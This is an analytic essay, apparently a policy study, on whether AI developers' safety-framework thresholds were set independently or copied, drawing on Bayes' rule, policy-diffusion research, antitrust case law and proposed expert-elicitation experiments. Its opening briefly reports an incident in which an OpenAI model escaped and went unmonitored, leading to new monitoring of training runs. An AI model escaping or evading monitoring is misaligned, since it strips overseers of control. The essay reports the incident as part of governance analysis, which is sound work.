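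OpenAI's rewrite was a response to evidence from within the company, including its own accident, whatever its rivals had written. In August 2026 it said that the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The Next Web attributes the decision to the Hugging Face breach and the finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. It then required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computation.

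OpenAI does not seem to have published its new framework by the beginning of December 2026. It kept using the old levels, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on November 18, describes its practices from training to release without replacing the framework. There is no sign yet that other developers have followed. Anthropic's latest known version dates from July and Google DeepMind's from April, both before OpenAI's announcement.

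Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have reported incidents of their own, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Each therefore has its own reason to add rules on monitoring, so it will be hard to tell whether any new rules follow OpenAI's. An assessor should decide now what would count as following. A general promise to monitor training runs would not, since a company could make one in response to its own incidents. OpenAI's new system aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and the same figure in another framework would be better evidence because nothing about the danger requires exactly 30.

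Sometimes one developer follows another publicly, and it is clear who moved first without calculating a likelihood ratio. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to it. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four groups of assessors. OpenAI may still have thought the decision through, and the example concerns outside checks rather than thresholds.

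A very short gap can count against copying. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. OpenAI published its own proposals within hours, including agreed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Few companies could write and approve such a text that quickly. OpenAI more likely had a draft ready and chose when to release it, so Amodei could have influenced the date but not much of the content. If such limits become part of a law or the rules of the planned industry standards body, they will be another common source of similar thresholds.

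### Learning and imitation

Political scientists who study how policies spread distinguish learning, in which a government looks at what a policy achieved elsewhere, from imitation, in which it looks at who adopted the policy. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tested for both in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), which covers three kinds of antismoking policy in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, imitated larger cities, and responded to economic competition and pressure from state governments. Imitation faded sooner than the other three effects, and larger cities were better at learning and less likely to imitate.

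If AI developers behave like cities, imitation should appear soon after a prominent company changes its thresholds and be most common among smaller firms. Learning can take longer because a follower has to wait for results. Firms differ from cities, so the comparison only suggests where to look first.

In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008), Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter modelled governments that learn from each other's experiments and others that learn only from their own. Both kinds produced many of the patterns that researchers had taken as proof of diffusion. This is another form of the reflection problem, because governments with similar problems will try similar policies, keep those that work, and end up alike without learning from each other.

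The retreat from fixed testing schedules is consistent with both independent agreement and herding. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter one made its teams run frequent tests when they should have been improving them. It also admitted that its latest tests had been three days late. Zvi notes that Anthropic dropped its rule about growth in computation too, in 2026. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 has no fixed interval or multiple, and NAVER gave up its own rule in July 2026. Google DeepMind and NAVER could have learned from Anthropic's published experience, or each could have found the schedule impractical on its own. Blind imitation is the least likely explanation, because NAVER moved 21 months after Anthropic's first change and for its own reasons.

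Anthropic's list of changes also helps to trace where the sixfold figure came from. The company's 2023 policy had a sixfold safety buffer, which it removed in October 2024. Google DeepMind cited that policy in May 2024 when it adopted its sixfold testing rule, so it is less likely to have chosen the number independently. The factor of six that NAVER appears to have taken from Google DeepMind may therefore have come from Anthropic.

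### Too few revisions for statistics

An assessor of safety frameworks has about a dozen developers to compare, and most of them have revised their frameworks once or not at all. Welch and the earnings researchers had thousands of judgments, and Shipan and Volden had 675 cities.

An example shows how little a statistical test could find. Suppose one developer changes a feature, and each of the other eleven would have a 10% chance of making the same change within six months without following anyone. On average 1.1 of them would do so. The probability that three or more do is

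$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{11}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{11-k} \approx 0.09,$$

so even three matching revisions would not meet the usual 5% standard. It would take four. And if following tripled each developer's chance to 30%, four or more would make the change only 43% of the time, so the test would miss real following more often than it found it.

The calculation is also too optimistic. It assumes that the eleven developers act separately, but a deadline or an accident can move several at once. It also assumes that the assessor knows the 10% figure, which nobody does.

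Comparing a few cases closely is more useful, because each contains more information than a yes or no. For the split between known and novel weapons, the evidence includes dates, definitions, three versions in which Anthropic did not adopt it, and a rival that chose a different division. These details are more informative than the fact that two companies have a similar pair of tiers. The comparison works best when two developers faced the same news and only one had a reason to follow, or when a developer did not make a change that its rivals had just made. It cannot provide a rate of herding for the industry, so each shared threshold needs its own investigation.

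## Records and experiments that show how a threshold was chosen

The most useful evidence for such an investigation is usually inside the companies. Suppose Bexley publishes the same novice threshold as Arden. The text will look the same whether Bexley's scientists worked it out from past attacks or its lawyers took it from Arden. But the minutes of Bexley's meetings will record an argument about attackers in the first case and a comparison with Arden's framework in the second. Minutes can also show what would have changed Bexley's decision, which is where the two explanations differ.

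An invented example shows how much stronger a dated memo can be as evidence than a published explanation. Suppose that 60% of developers that assess the risk themselves leave a dated memo giving reasons for rejecting some other threshold, and that 5% of copiers do. The memo then has a likelihood ratio of $0.60/0.05 = 12$ in favor of a separate assessment. Suppose also that 90% of developers that assess the risk themselves publish an explanation of their threshold, and that 60% of copiers do too, since reasons are easy to write afterwards. The published explanation has a ratio of only $0.90/0.60 = 1.5$.

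The ratio of 12 applies only if the investigator sees the whole file. If Bexley has hundreds of memos and picks which one to release, it could probably find one that looks thoughtful even if it had copied the threshold.

### Which evidence to trust most

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how well they show whether a developer made its own assessment.

| Evidence | What it can show | Motives that could colour it |
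|---|---|---|
| Drafts and minutes | Which options the team considered, and when it read other frameworks | Lawyers may keep awkward matters out of writing |
| Testimony from drafters | Who proposed a threshold, and why | Pride, loyalty to an employer, fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement |
| Stated derivations | The method that the developer claims to have used | Every developer wants to look as if it reasoned for itself |
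| Citations and acknowledgments | Contact with an earlier text or an adviser | A company may thank a respected adviser and leave out a rival |
| Public claims of influence | Who might have led | The person making the claim gains credit from it |

Testimony ranks above stated derivations because an investigator can question drafters separately and compare their answers. An acknowledgment can be nearly conclusive if the only question is whether two companies were in contact. A statement also deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when a company admits it followed someone else.

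### What is on record

METR says it introduced the concept of these policies in 2023, and the claim is believable even though it benefits METR. METR publicly explained the idea on September 26, 2023, a week after Anthropic published its policy. But in that policy Anthropic thanked METR's predecessor for its advice, and it had no obvious reason to share the credit for an idea of its own. METR's claim covers only the idea of a safety framework, though, and METR doesn't claim to have told anyone where to put a biological threshold.

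The Frontier Model Forum's role is less certain. It says its 2025 brief on the non-expert threshold came from discussions among its member firms and the wider biosafety community, with participants from academia, industry and government. All six firms had published their thresholds by then, with OpenAI's coming last, four weeks before the brief. So the brief can't have caused the agreement it describes, but the discussions could have. If the companies' experts met in 2024, before most of the companies had frameworks, the meetings may have been a common source for the thresholds or even a form of coordination. If they met in the spring of 2025, they were comparing finished work. The Forum gives no dates for the discussions and no record of what each expert thought beforehand.

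The brief cites a possible older source, a June 2023 paper by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink. He argued that language models would mainly lower the barriers for non-experts, while specialised biological design tools would mainly help sophisticated actors make more harmful weapons. OpenAI and Microsoft could have taken their pairing of beginners and experts from the research literature. However, Sandbrink assigned the two dangers to different kinds of tool, while OpenAI applied both to a single model. An investigator should look for references to his paper in the companies' early drafts.

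Google DeepMind has been fairly open about what it borrowed. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the framework "follows the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for such policies in its October 2023 guidance. They attributed the capability levels to the company's own research. Its staff studied how a model could cause severe harm in each area, then worked out the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in it. The staff also had a set of tests they had tried on the company's models, and predictions from a team of forecasters.

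Google DeepMind plausibly borrowed the format of its framework and worked out the contents itself. But the tests mostly concerned models that act autonomously, so they support the levels for autonomy and cyberattacks better than the one for biology. Dragan and colleagues also hoped that sharing their approach would help others agree on standards, so the company wanted some of the later similarity to its framework.

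Other developers have published less about their reasons. In the passages that METR quotes, Microsoft says its thresholds are qualitative to leave room for judgment while the science is young, but it doesn't explain why it set them where it did. Magic called its levels "illustrative" and promised to develop detailed tests with expert advice. G42 had help from SaferAI. OpenAI says it keeps a threat model for each risk it tracks, and that an internal safety group reviews and approves these models. OpenAI should therefore have files on how it chose its thresholds, and an investigator can ask for them by name.

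### Claims of influence

When Anthropic announced its first policy in 2023, it said it hoped the policy would inspire policymakers and other companies. Its chief executive, Amodei, now says this general strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", has had a good deal of success. In November 2026 he wrote that when recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

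If thresholds spread this way, Amodei's claim would be evidence of herding, since a company that adopts a threshold to attract staff hasn't learned anything about biological weapons. But Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company, and he has a strong interest in the claim because he uses it to justify Anthropic's existence. The recruits' statements are doubtful too. Zvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and that rivals would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

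A rival could also start publishing thresholds under this pressure and still choose the thresholds itself. To use Amodei's claim as evidence about a particular threshold, an assessor would need an internal message from the rival, dated before the rival's decision, that mentions both the threshold and the recruit's comment.

### The planned standards body

The companies may soon write some of their standards together. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

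The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies modeled SAFA on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. These details come from unnamed sources. No news of a launch seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

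*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the fullest account of the planned work, suggests that SAFA could affect thresholds directly. SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation and decide how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. It would also certify auditors and set rules for reporting incidents. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, whose earlier organisation METR grew out of. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. If both joined, people who helped to shape the first frameworks would also advise on the common standard.

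A second common source is a voluntary accord with the White House that six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have signed. They agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Assessors should therefore save every current framework before these dates, because later similarities will be much harder to interpret. Meta could be a useful comparison. It signed the accord, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports. If SAFA's members adopt a new threshold and Meta does not, SAFA is a more likely source than the accord.

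Competition law gives the companies a reason to be careful about what they write down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for common safety standards but warned that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging". He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than this dispute suggests. Until the law is clearer, company lawyers have good reason to stress independence in the minutes and discourage notes about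 rivals, so a file that doesn't mention other companies would be weak evidence that nobody looked at them.

### How courts treat parallel conduct

American courts have dealt with a similar problem for almost a century. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices but allows them to charge the same price independently. A court that sees only matching behaviour has to decide whether it resulted from an agreement.

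In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed its films after their first run. The letter named all eight, so each knew that the others had received the same request. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement. The Court also held against the distributors their failure to call the responsible executives as witnesses.

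The Court reached the opposite result in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954). Several distributors had refused to supply new films to a suburban Baltimore cinema, but each had a sensible commercial reason to prefer downtown cinemas. The Court said it had never held that parallel behaviour alone proves an agreement. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), the Court added that a plaintiff's evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently.

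Courts therefore look for additional facts, which lawyers call plus factors. These are usually a motive to conspire, behaviour that would hurt a company if its rivals did not do the same, and signs that the companies communicated. The main objection is that several of these facts are also common among competitors with no agreement. In a market with few sellers, each has a motive to match the others and may raise its price only because it expects them to follow. William Kovacic and three colleagues complained in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (2011) that courts had no sound way to rank these factors by how much they prove.

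The same objection applies to safety frameworks. A strict threshold can cost a developer sales if its rivals have none, so a court might treat strict thresholds at six companies as a plus factor. But Anthropic published its policy before any rival had one, which shows that a company can find a framework worthwhile even when its rivals have none.

Even an internal message may not settle the matter. In a 2015 case about text message prices, a T-Mobile employee had called a price rise "colusive" in an email. The appeals court still found too little evidence of an agreement, because a company can follow its rivals' prices without agreeing to.

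The comparison with antitrust fails at this point for an official who is counting independent judgments. A court treats a company that merely follows a leader as acting independently, because following is legal, but the follower's threshold tells the official almost nothing that the leader's didn't. A company could therefore be herding without having agreed to anything, and a finding by the Federal Trade Commission that the developers had not colluded would not show that their six thresholds were separate assessments.

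Records are hard to get in both settings. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that regional telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories, because it contained too few facts suggesting that they had agreed to do so. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the Court had ended the case before the companies had to hand over any documents, where such facts are usually found. An official who demands proof of herding before asking for a developer's files would likewise be demanding evidence that is usually in those files.

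### Sealed estimates

Better records would help with future thresholds, and an experiment could show whether the companies' experts agree when they can't see each other's answers. The experiment could be modeled on two established methods. In the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds an open discussion between two private rounds and doesn't force the group to agree.

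The question must be one the experts can't answer by repeating a framework. No framework puts a number on "significantly", so the organisers could ask how many more of 1,000 people with a basic science degree must be able to complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks with a model than with the internet alone before the developer should apply stronger safeguards. They would ask the same about people with no scientific training and about trained biologists. In an IDEA exercise, each expert gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest one, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. This question has no true answer, so the range would show which answers the expert considers defensible.

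Each company's experts would send their answers and reasons to a neutral organiser, who would keep them sealed until all had arrived. After the discussion, everyone would answer privately again. If $x_1$ is an expert's first answer, $x_2$ the second and $\ell$ the leading company's first answer, the share of the distance that the expert moved towards the leader is

$$w = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{x_1 - \ell}.$$

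Suppose Bexley's expert first says 80 people, Arden's says 20, and Bexley's then changes to 30. The share is $50/60$, or 83%.

A large shift doesn't prove herding, since Arden's expert may have had a good argument. To find out, the organisers could show half the experts only the other companies' numbers and the other half only their reasons, without names or numbers. Experts who change their answer after seeing only the numbers are deferring, while those who change it after reading the anonymous reasons are learning something. To test whether reputation sways experts, the organisers could also show everyone the same argument but tell only some of them that it came from a famous company.

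A 2011 experiment supports keeping the first round private. Jan Lorenz and colleagues repeatedly asked 144 students in Switzerland the same factual questions, such as the length of a border. Students who saw the others' estimates gave increasingly similar answers and grew more confident, but the group's answers became no more accurate.

The organisers also need authors who had little contact with the developers, such as biosafety officers in countries without a leading AI company. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

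| Explanation | Companies' first answers | Second answers | Authors outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | Close, but for different reasons | Little change | Close to the companies' answers |
| Same evidence | Close, citing the same studies | Little change | Close if they have read those studies |
| Common source | Close, with one adviser's reasons | Little change | Different, even if they have read the same studies |
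| Imitation | Scattered | Followers move to the leader's number | Scattered |
| Coordination | Scattered, unless the companies prepared their answers together | One agreed number, which the experts defend because it is shared | Scattered |

The organisers should count companies as well as people. Suppose that 25 of 30 company experts, five from each of six companies, would put the main threshold at novices, and that 15 of 30 outsiders would. If all the experts judged separately, the difference divided by its standard error is

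$$\frac{1/3}{\sqrt{\frac{(5/6)(1/6)}{30} + \frac{(1/2)(1/2)}{30}}} \approx 2.9,$$

which is well above the usual cut-off of about 2. But if colleagues always agree, the companies supplied only six separate answers. Replacing the first 30 with 6 lowers the result to 1.9, and the difference could be chance. Asking more people at the same companies would not fix this.

### What could spoil the test

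The most serious problem is that the experts have been reading each other's frameworks for three years. Someone who has seen "novice" in six documents can't easily say what they would have thought without them. Asking experts for the missing number on uplift would avoid part of this problem, and so would asking about a danger that no framework covers yet. The experiment would also work better if it were run before SAFA publishes its first standard.

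Experts may also answer strategically if they expect a regulator to use the results. A company that wants a lax rule can tell its staff to give high numbers, or send only experts who share its view. To limit this, the organisers could publish answers without company names and choose experts at random from a full list of the biosecurity staff. They could also include questions that will later have a known answer, such as the result of the next laboratory trial. Even specialists find such results hard to predict. The designers of the largest trial so far did not expect so few participants to finish. The threshold estimates of experts who do badly on these questions would deserve less weight.

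Outsiders haven't seen the companies' confidential test results, so their answers may differ only because they know less. The organisers could give everyone the same briefing, but the briefing would then become a common source. A reasonable compromise is to brief half the outsiders and compare the two halves' answers.

The experiment also needs a record of how each company turns expert opinion into policy, since executives can overrule their scientists. A regulator could require developers to file a short note before they publish or change a threshold. The note would list the alternatives they rejected and why, the frameworks and advisers they consulted and when, and the findings that would make them reconsider. American agencies have had to describe alternatives in their environmental impact statements since 1970, and critics often complain that they decide first and write up the alternatives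 later. Developers could do the same with their notes. A dated note that the scientists write before anyone compares rival frameworks would be harder to fake. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has promised "employee-like access" could check it against earlier drafts if their terms covered threshold decisions.

None of this can show how the developers chose the thresholds of 2023 to 2025. Sealed estimates would show only what their experts think now. The evidence is in any surviving drafts and in the memories of the people who wrote the thresholds, some of whom have probably changed employers. Investigators should interview them separately and soon.

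## Combining the signs and counting the independent judgments

Most assessors will have to decide without the companies' drafts or minutes. They will have a handful of weak published signs, some favoring copying and some not, and need a way to add them up. The standard way is the odds form of Bayes' rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains for evidence in court:

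$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \text{LR}_1 \times \text{LR}_2 \times \cdots$$

The starting odds are how likely copying seemed, compared with separate assessment, before the assessor looked at the signs. Here, a ratio above 1 favors copying and one below 1 favors separate assessment. Multiplying even odds by ratios of 4 and 0.5 gives 2 to 1 odds for copying.

Computer scientists use the same arithmetic to find websites that copy each other's data. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) takes the logarithm of each ratio, so the scores can be added rather than multiplied. In its worked example, two sites that are each right only 20% of the time give the same value, which is almost certainly false. There are 50 false values they could have given, and a copier takes 80% of its data from its source. The match scores 3.89, which means it is about 49 times as likely if one site copied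 the other as if they worked independently. If the two sites had given different values, the score would have been $\ln 0.2$, or about −1.6, which divides the odds of copying by five.

### One feature at a time

The assessor should do this calculation separately for each feature, because the parts of a framework can have different origins. The ratio of 16 for Bexley's eleven-week testing interval belongs only in the calculation about testing.

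Partial copying is common on the web too, and *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests a way to spot it. If a site's accuracy on the data it shares with another site differs a lot from its accuracy on everything else, it probably copied the shared part. Nobody can measure the accuracy of a threshold, but an assessor can compare the reasons given for shared and unshared choices. If Bexley explains all its choices except the ones that match Arden's, the assessor has reason to suspect it copied those.

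The odds that Bexley's drafters saw Arden's text also need to be calculated separately from the odds that they let Arden's judgment replace their own. Forensic scientists similarly distinguish between who left a trace and who committed the crime.

### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one allows for the signs already counted. For two signs $A$ and $B$, the full expression is

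$$\frac{P(A, B \mid \text{copying})}{P(A, B \mid \text{separate})} = \frac{P(A \mid \text{copying})}{P(A \mid \text{separate})} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, \text{copying})}{P(B \mid A, \text{separate})}.$$

A Los Angeles jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins of robbery after a prosecutor treated related features as independent. He had a mathematician multiply the frequencies of six features of the robbers, including a beard (1 in 10) and a mustache (1 in 4), which gave 1 in 12 million. But many men with beards also have mustaches, so the mustache should have lowered the probability by much less than a factor of four. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968, and also objected that the frequencies had no reliable source.

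NAVER's testing rule invites the same mistake. It shares three months and a sixfold rise with Google DeepMind's, and the illustrative inputs used earlier gave those two numbers a ratio of 20. NAVER also measured the rise by "performance", a word that Google DeepMind used in its footnote on effective compute. To give that word a ratio, suppose that:

- 80% of copiers keep both numbers, as before, and 60% of those also write "performance", so 48% of all copiers do both;
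- 32% of developers working alone would have any rule about the growth of their models, and half of those would measure it by performance, which makes 16%.

Taken alone, the word has a ratio of $0.48/0.16 = 3$. Starting from even odds, the two signs seem to give

$$1 \times 20 \times 3 = 60,$$

or 60 to 1 for copying. But most of that 3 comes from NAVER having a growth rule at all, and the sixfold rise had already told us that. Among developers with both numbers, 60% of copiers and 50% of the others would write "performance", so the word adds only $0.60/0.50 = 1.2$. The correct odds are $20 \times 1.2 = 24$ to 1.

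The overcount is harmless here because the correct odds of 24 to 1 already mean a 96% probability of copying. It would matter to someone who initially thought copying was unlikely. If the starting odds of copying are 1 to 30, the wrong calculation gives 2 to 1 for copying, while the correct one gives 0.8 to 1, which slightly favors separate work.

### A common source as a third explanation

Odds of 24 to 1 equal a probability of 96% only if copying and separate assessment are the only possible explanations. NAVER and Google DeepMind could also have taken the number from the same adviser or document. With three explanations, it is easier to give each a starting probability, multiply it by the chance of seeing the signs if that explanation were true, and divide each result by the sum of all three.

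Suppose a common source would have given both companies both numbers 40% of the time, and NAVER would then have written "performance" in half of those cases.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of both signs | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate assessment | 40% | 0.02 | 0.008 | 3% |
| NAVER copied Google DeepMind | 40% | 0.48 | 0.192 | 80% |
| Common source | 20% | 0.20 | 0.040 | 17% |

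Copying is still 24 times as likely as separate assessment, but its probability is now 80%. This hardly matters for counting NAVER's opinion, since NAVER did not work out the number alone if it copied or if both companies had a common source. It matters more for Google DeepMind, because if there was a common source, its six was not its own choice either.

Research on copied data often merges these explanations. *Data Fusion* (2015) counts two sources as copying if they get the same data, directly or through others, from a common source, which can be one of the two. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) distinguishes between several sources copying one original and a source copying from another copier, and notes that either can be mistaken for direct copying when sources are tested one pair at a time. If the sixfold figure passed from Anthropic's safety buffer to Google DeepMind and then to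 NAVER, all three pairs of companies would share it, although only Google DeepMind and NAVER would have borrowed it.

### The non-expert biological threshold

The evidence on biology is much weaker. Amazon is a useful test, because it published its threshold after Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published theirs and shares no rare phrase or number with them. With illustrative ratios again, the signs are these:

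- Amazon chose the non-expert, as the others did. Many teams would do that without help, so the ratio is 1.2.
- Its baseline and its word for the size of the uplift differ from theirs. A copier would be somewhat less likely to differ, so the ratio is 0.7.
- It gave no figure for how much help is too much, and neither did the others. A copier would inherit that gap, but the difficulty of measuring uplift could produce it too, so the ratio is 1.5.

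Timing has a ratio of about 1, because no large laboratory trial had reported when Amazon published. From even odds, the result is

$$1.2 \times 0.7 \times 1.5 = 1.26,$$

a probability of 56% for copying. An assessor who ended there would have learned almost nothing from the published text, and should say so.

The 44% chance that Amazon assessed the risk separately falls once a common source is added as a third explanation. If copying, a common source and separate assessment start with equal probabilities, and a shared adviser would produce these signs as readily as copying would, the chance of separate assessment is $1/(1.26 + 1.26 + 1)$, or 28%. The drop from 44% comes from the starting probabilities, not the signs, so the assessor has to defend those probabilities too.

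### Inputs that change the verdict

Since nobody knows the true inputs, the assessor should vary them and check whether the conclusion changes. *Legal Probabilism* offers the paternity case *State v. Boyd* (1983) as a model. An expert testified that only one unrelated man in 1,121 would match the child's genes as the defendant did. The court did not need to agree on how likely he was to be the father before the genetic evidence, because any starting probability above about 0.8% gives a final probability above 90%.

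The table applies the same treatment to both thresholds, leaving the common source aside.

| Change to the inputs | Chance that NAVER copied its testing rule | Chance that Amazon copied its biological threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 56% |
| Copying starts at 10%, not 50% | 73% | 12% |
| Copying starts at 75% | 99% | 79% |
| The combined ratio is half as large | 92% | 39% |
| The combined ratio is twice as large | 98% | 72% |
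| A dated memo turns up that rejects other options, with a ratio of 12 for separate assessment | 67% | 10% |

The verdict on NAVER is the same in every row. It would change only if the starting probability of copying were below 4%, or if sixfold rules were common. The faithfulness of copying makes little difference, because even if copiers always kept both numbers, the 20 would rise only to 25.

The verdict on Amazon changes with almost any input and mostly reflects what the assessor believed at the start. One genuine memo would be stronger evidence than all the published signs together, so an official with limited time should ask Amazon for its records rather than spend another month comparing texts.

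### From a verdict to a weight

A developer that may have copied still adds something, because it may not have. Suppose a separate assessment picks the right one of two thresholds 70% of the time, and a copier always repeats the leader. If the chance that Amazon copied is one half, the ratio by which its agreement supports the shared threshold is

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.85}{0.65} \approx 1.3.$$

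A fully separate assessment would have a ratio of $0.7/0.3$, or 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, Amazon's agreement is worth about a third of that.

The calculation uses one half instead of 56% to avoid counting Amazon's choice of the non-expert twice. We are now weighing that choice as agreement, so we leave its ratio of 1.2 out of the estimate of how likely Amazon was to have copied. The other two ratios give $0.7 \times 1.5 = 1.05$, which is practically even.

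### The effective number of judgments

For a whole group of developers, a short formula does this more quickly. Treat each threshold as an estimate of the right one with some error. There are $n$ estimates, each error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two developers have correlation $r$, which is 0 if they are unconnected and 1 if they are identical. The average of the estimates contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, so its own variance is

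$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right].$$

The average of $m$ fully independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgments:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$ and never passes it.

| Developers | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
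| 6 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Any number, at most | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out the general result for sources with normally distributed errors. Positively dependent sources are together worth a smaller number of independent ones, and they found the upper bounds "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same limit of $1/r$ for experts who give probabilities, and experts who merely replicate one another are together no more accurate than one of them alone.

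It is also useful to turn the formula around, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) does for surveys. To get the worth of $m$ independent judgments, an official needs

$$n = \frac{m(1-r)}{1 - mr}$$

developers. For three independent judgments that means six developers at a correlation of 0.2 and 21 at 0.3. At one third or above, no number is enough. Recruiting more companies to sign the same threshold is then pointless as a way to gather evidence, and the official should look for people whose mistakes would be different.

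### Votes and patterns of copying

A choice between novices and trained biologists is more like a vote than an estimate, so the formula is only a rough guide. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that a majority becomes almost certainly right as more people vote, provided each is right more than half the time and they vote independently. In 1992 Krishna Ladha showed that this can still hold when votes are correlated, if the average correlation between pairs of voters is small enough. But that conclusion concerns very large groups, and Kaniovski (2008) showed that when votes are positively correlated, enlarging a jury can make it less reliable until it reaches a certain size.

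The average correlation also leaves out who is connected to whom. Imagine six developers that all choose the same threshold, with 70% accuracy for anyone who works alone, and two ways in which they might be connected:

- Five developers each have a separate 50% chance of copying the sixth. The ratio in favor of their shared choice is $2.33 \times 1.31^5$, or about 8.9.
- There is a one-in-three chance that all six follow a single adviser and a two-in-three chance that all work alone. The ratio is

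$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}(0.7) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.7^6)}{\tfrac{1}{3}(0.3) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.3^6)} \approx 3.1.$$

The average correlation is one third under both separate copying and a possible common adviser, so the formula gives 2.25 effective judgments for each. Yet unanimity is nearly three times as strong evidence under separate copying as under a possible common adviser. Six developers working alone would have given a ratio of 161. An assessor who suspects one adviser behind all the thresholds should therefore trust unanimity even less than the formula suggests.

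Simulations in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) show how quickly agreement becomes less reassuring as the factors behind advisers' answers become correlated. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong in about one in 20 million cases. When those factors had a correlation of 0.2, this happened in about one in 2,000 cases, and at 0.5 it happened in one in 66.

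The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who don't copy each other can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts and methods. In Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, jurors' votes depend on the truth only through that evidence, so adding jurors can't correct for misleading evidence. If there is a 20% chance that the published research on biological uplift misleads everyone who reads it, there is still about a 20% chance that a hundred honest teams relying on it will all be wrong. So even if six developers chose similar thresholds without herding, their agreement doesn't amount to six independent judgments.

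### Errors that nobody can observe

The formula is hard to use on safety frameworks mainly because $r$ is the correlation between the developers' errors, not between their thresholds. Six identical thresholds could all be exactly right, in which case there would be no errors to correlate. Measuring $r$ requires knowing the right threshold, which would make the six opinions unnecessary.

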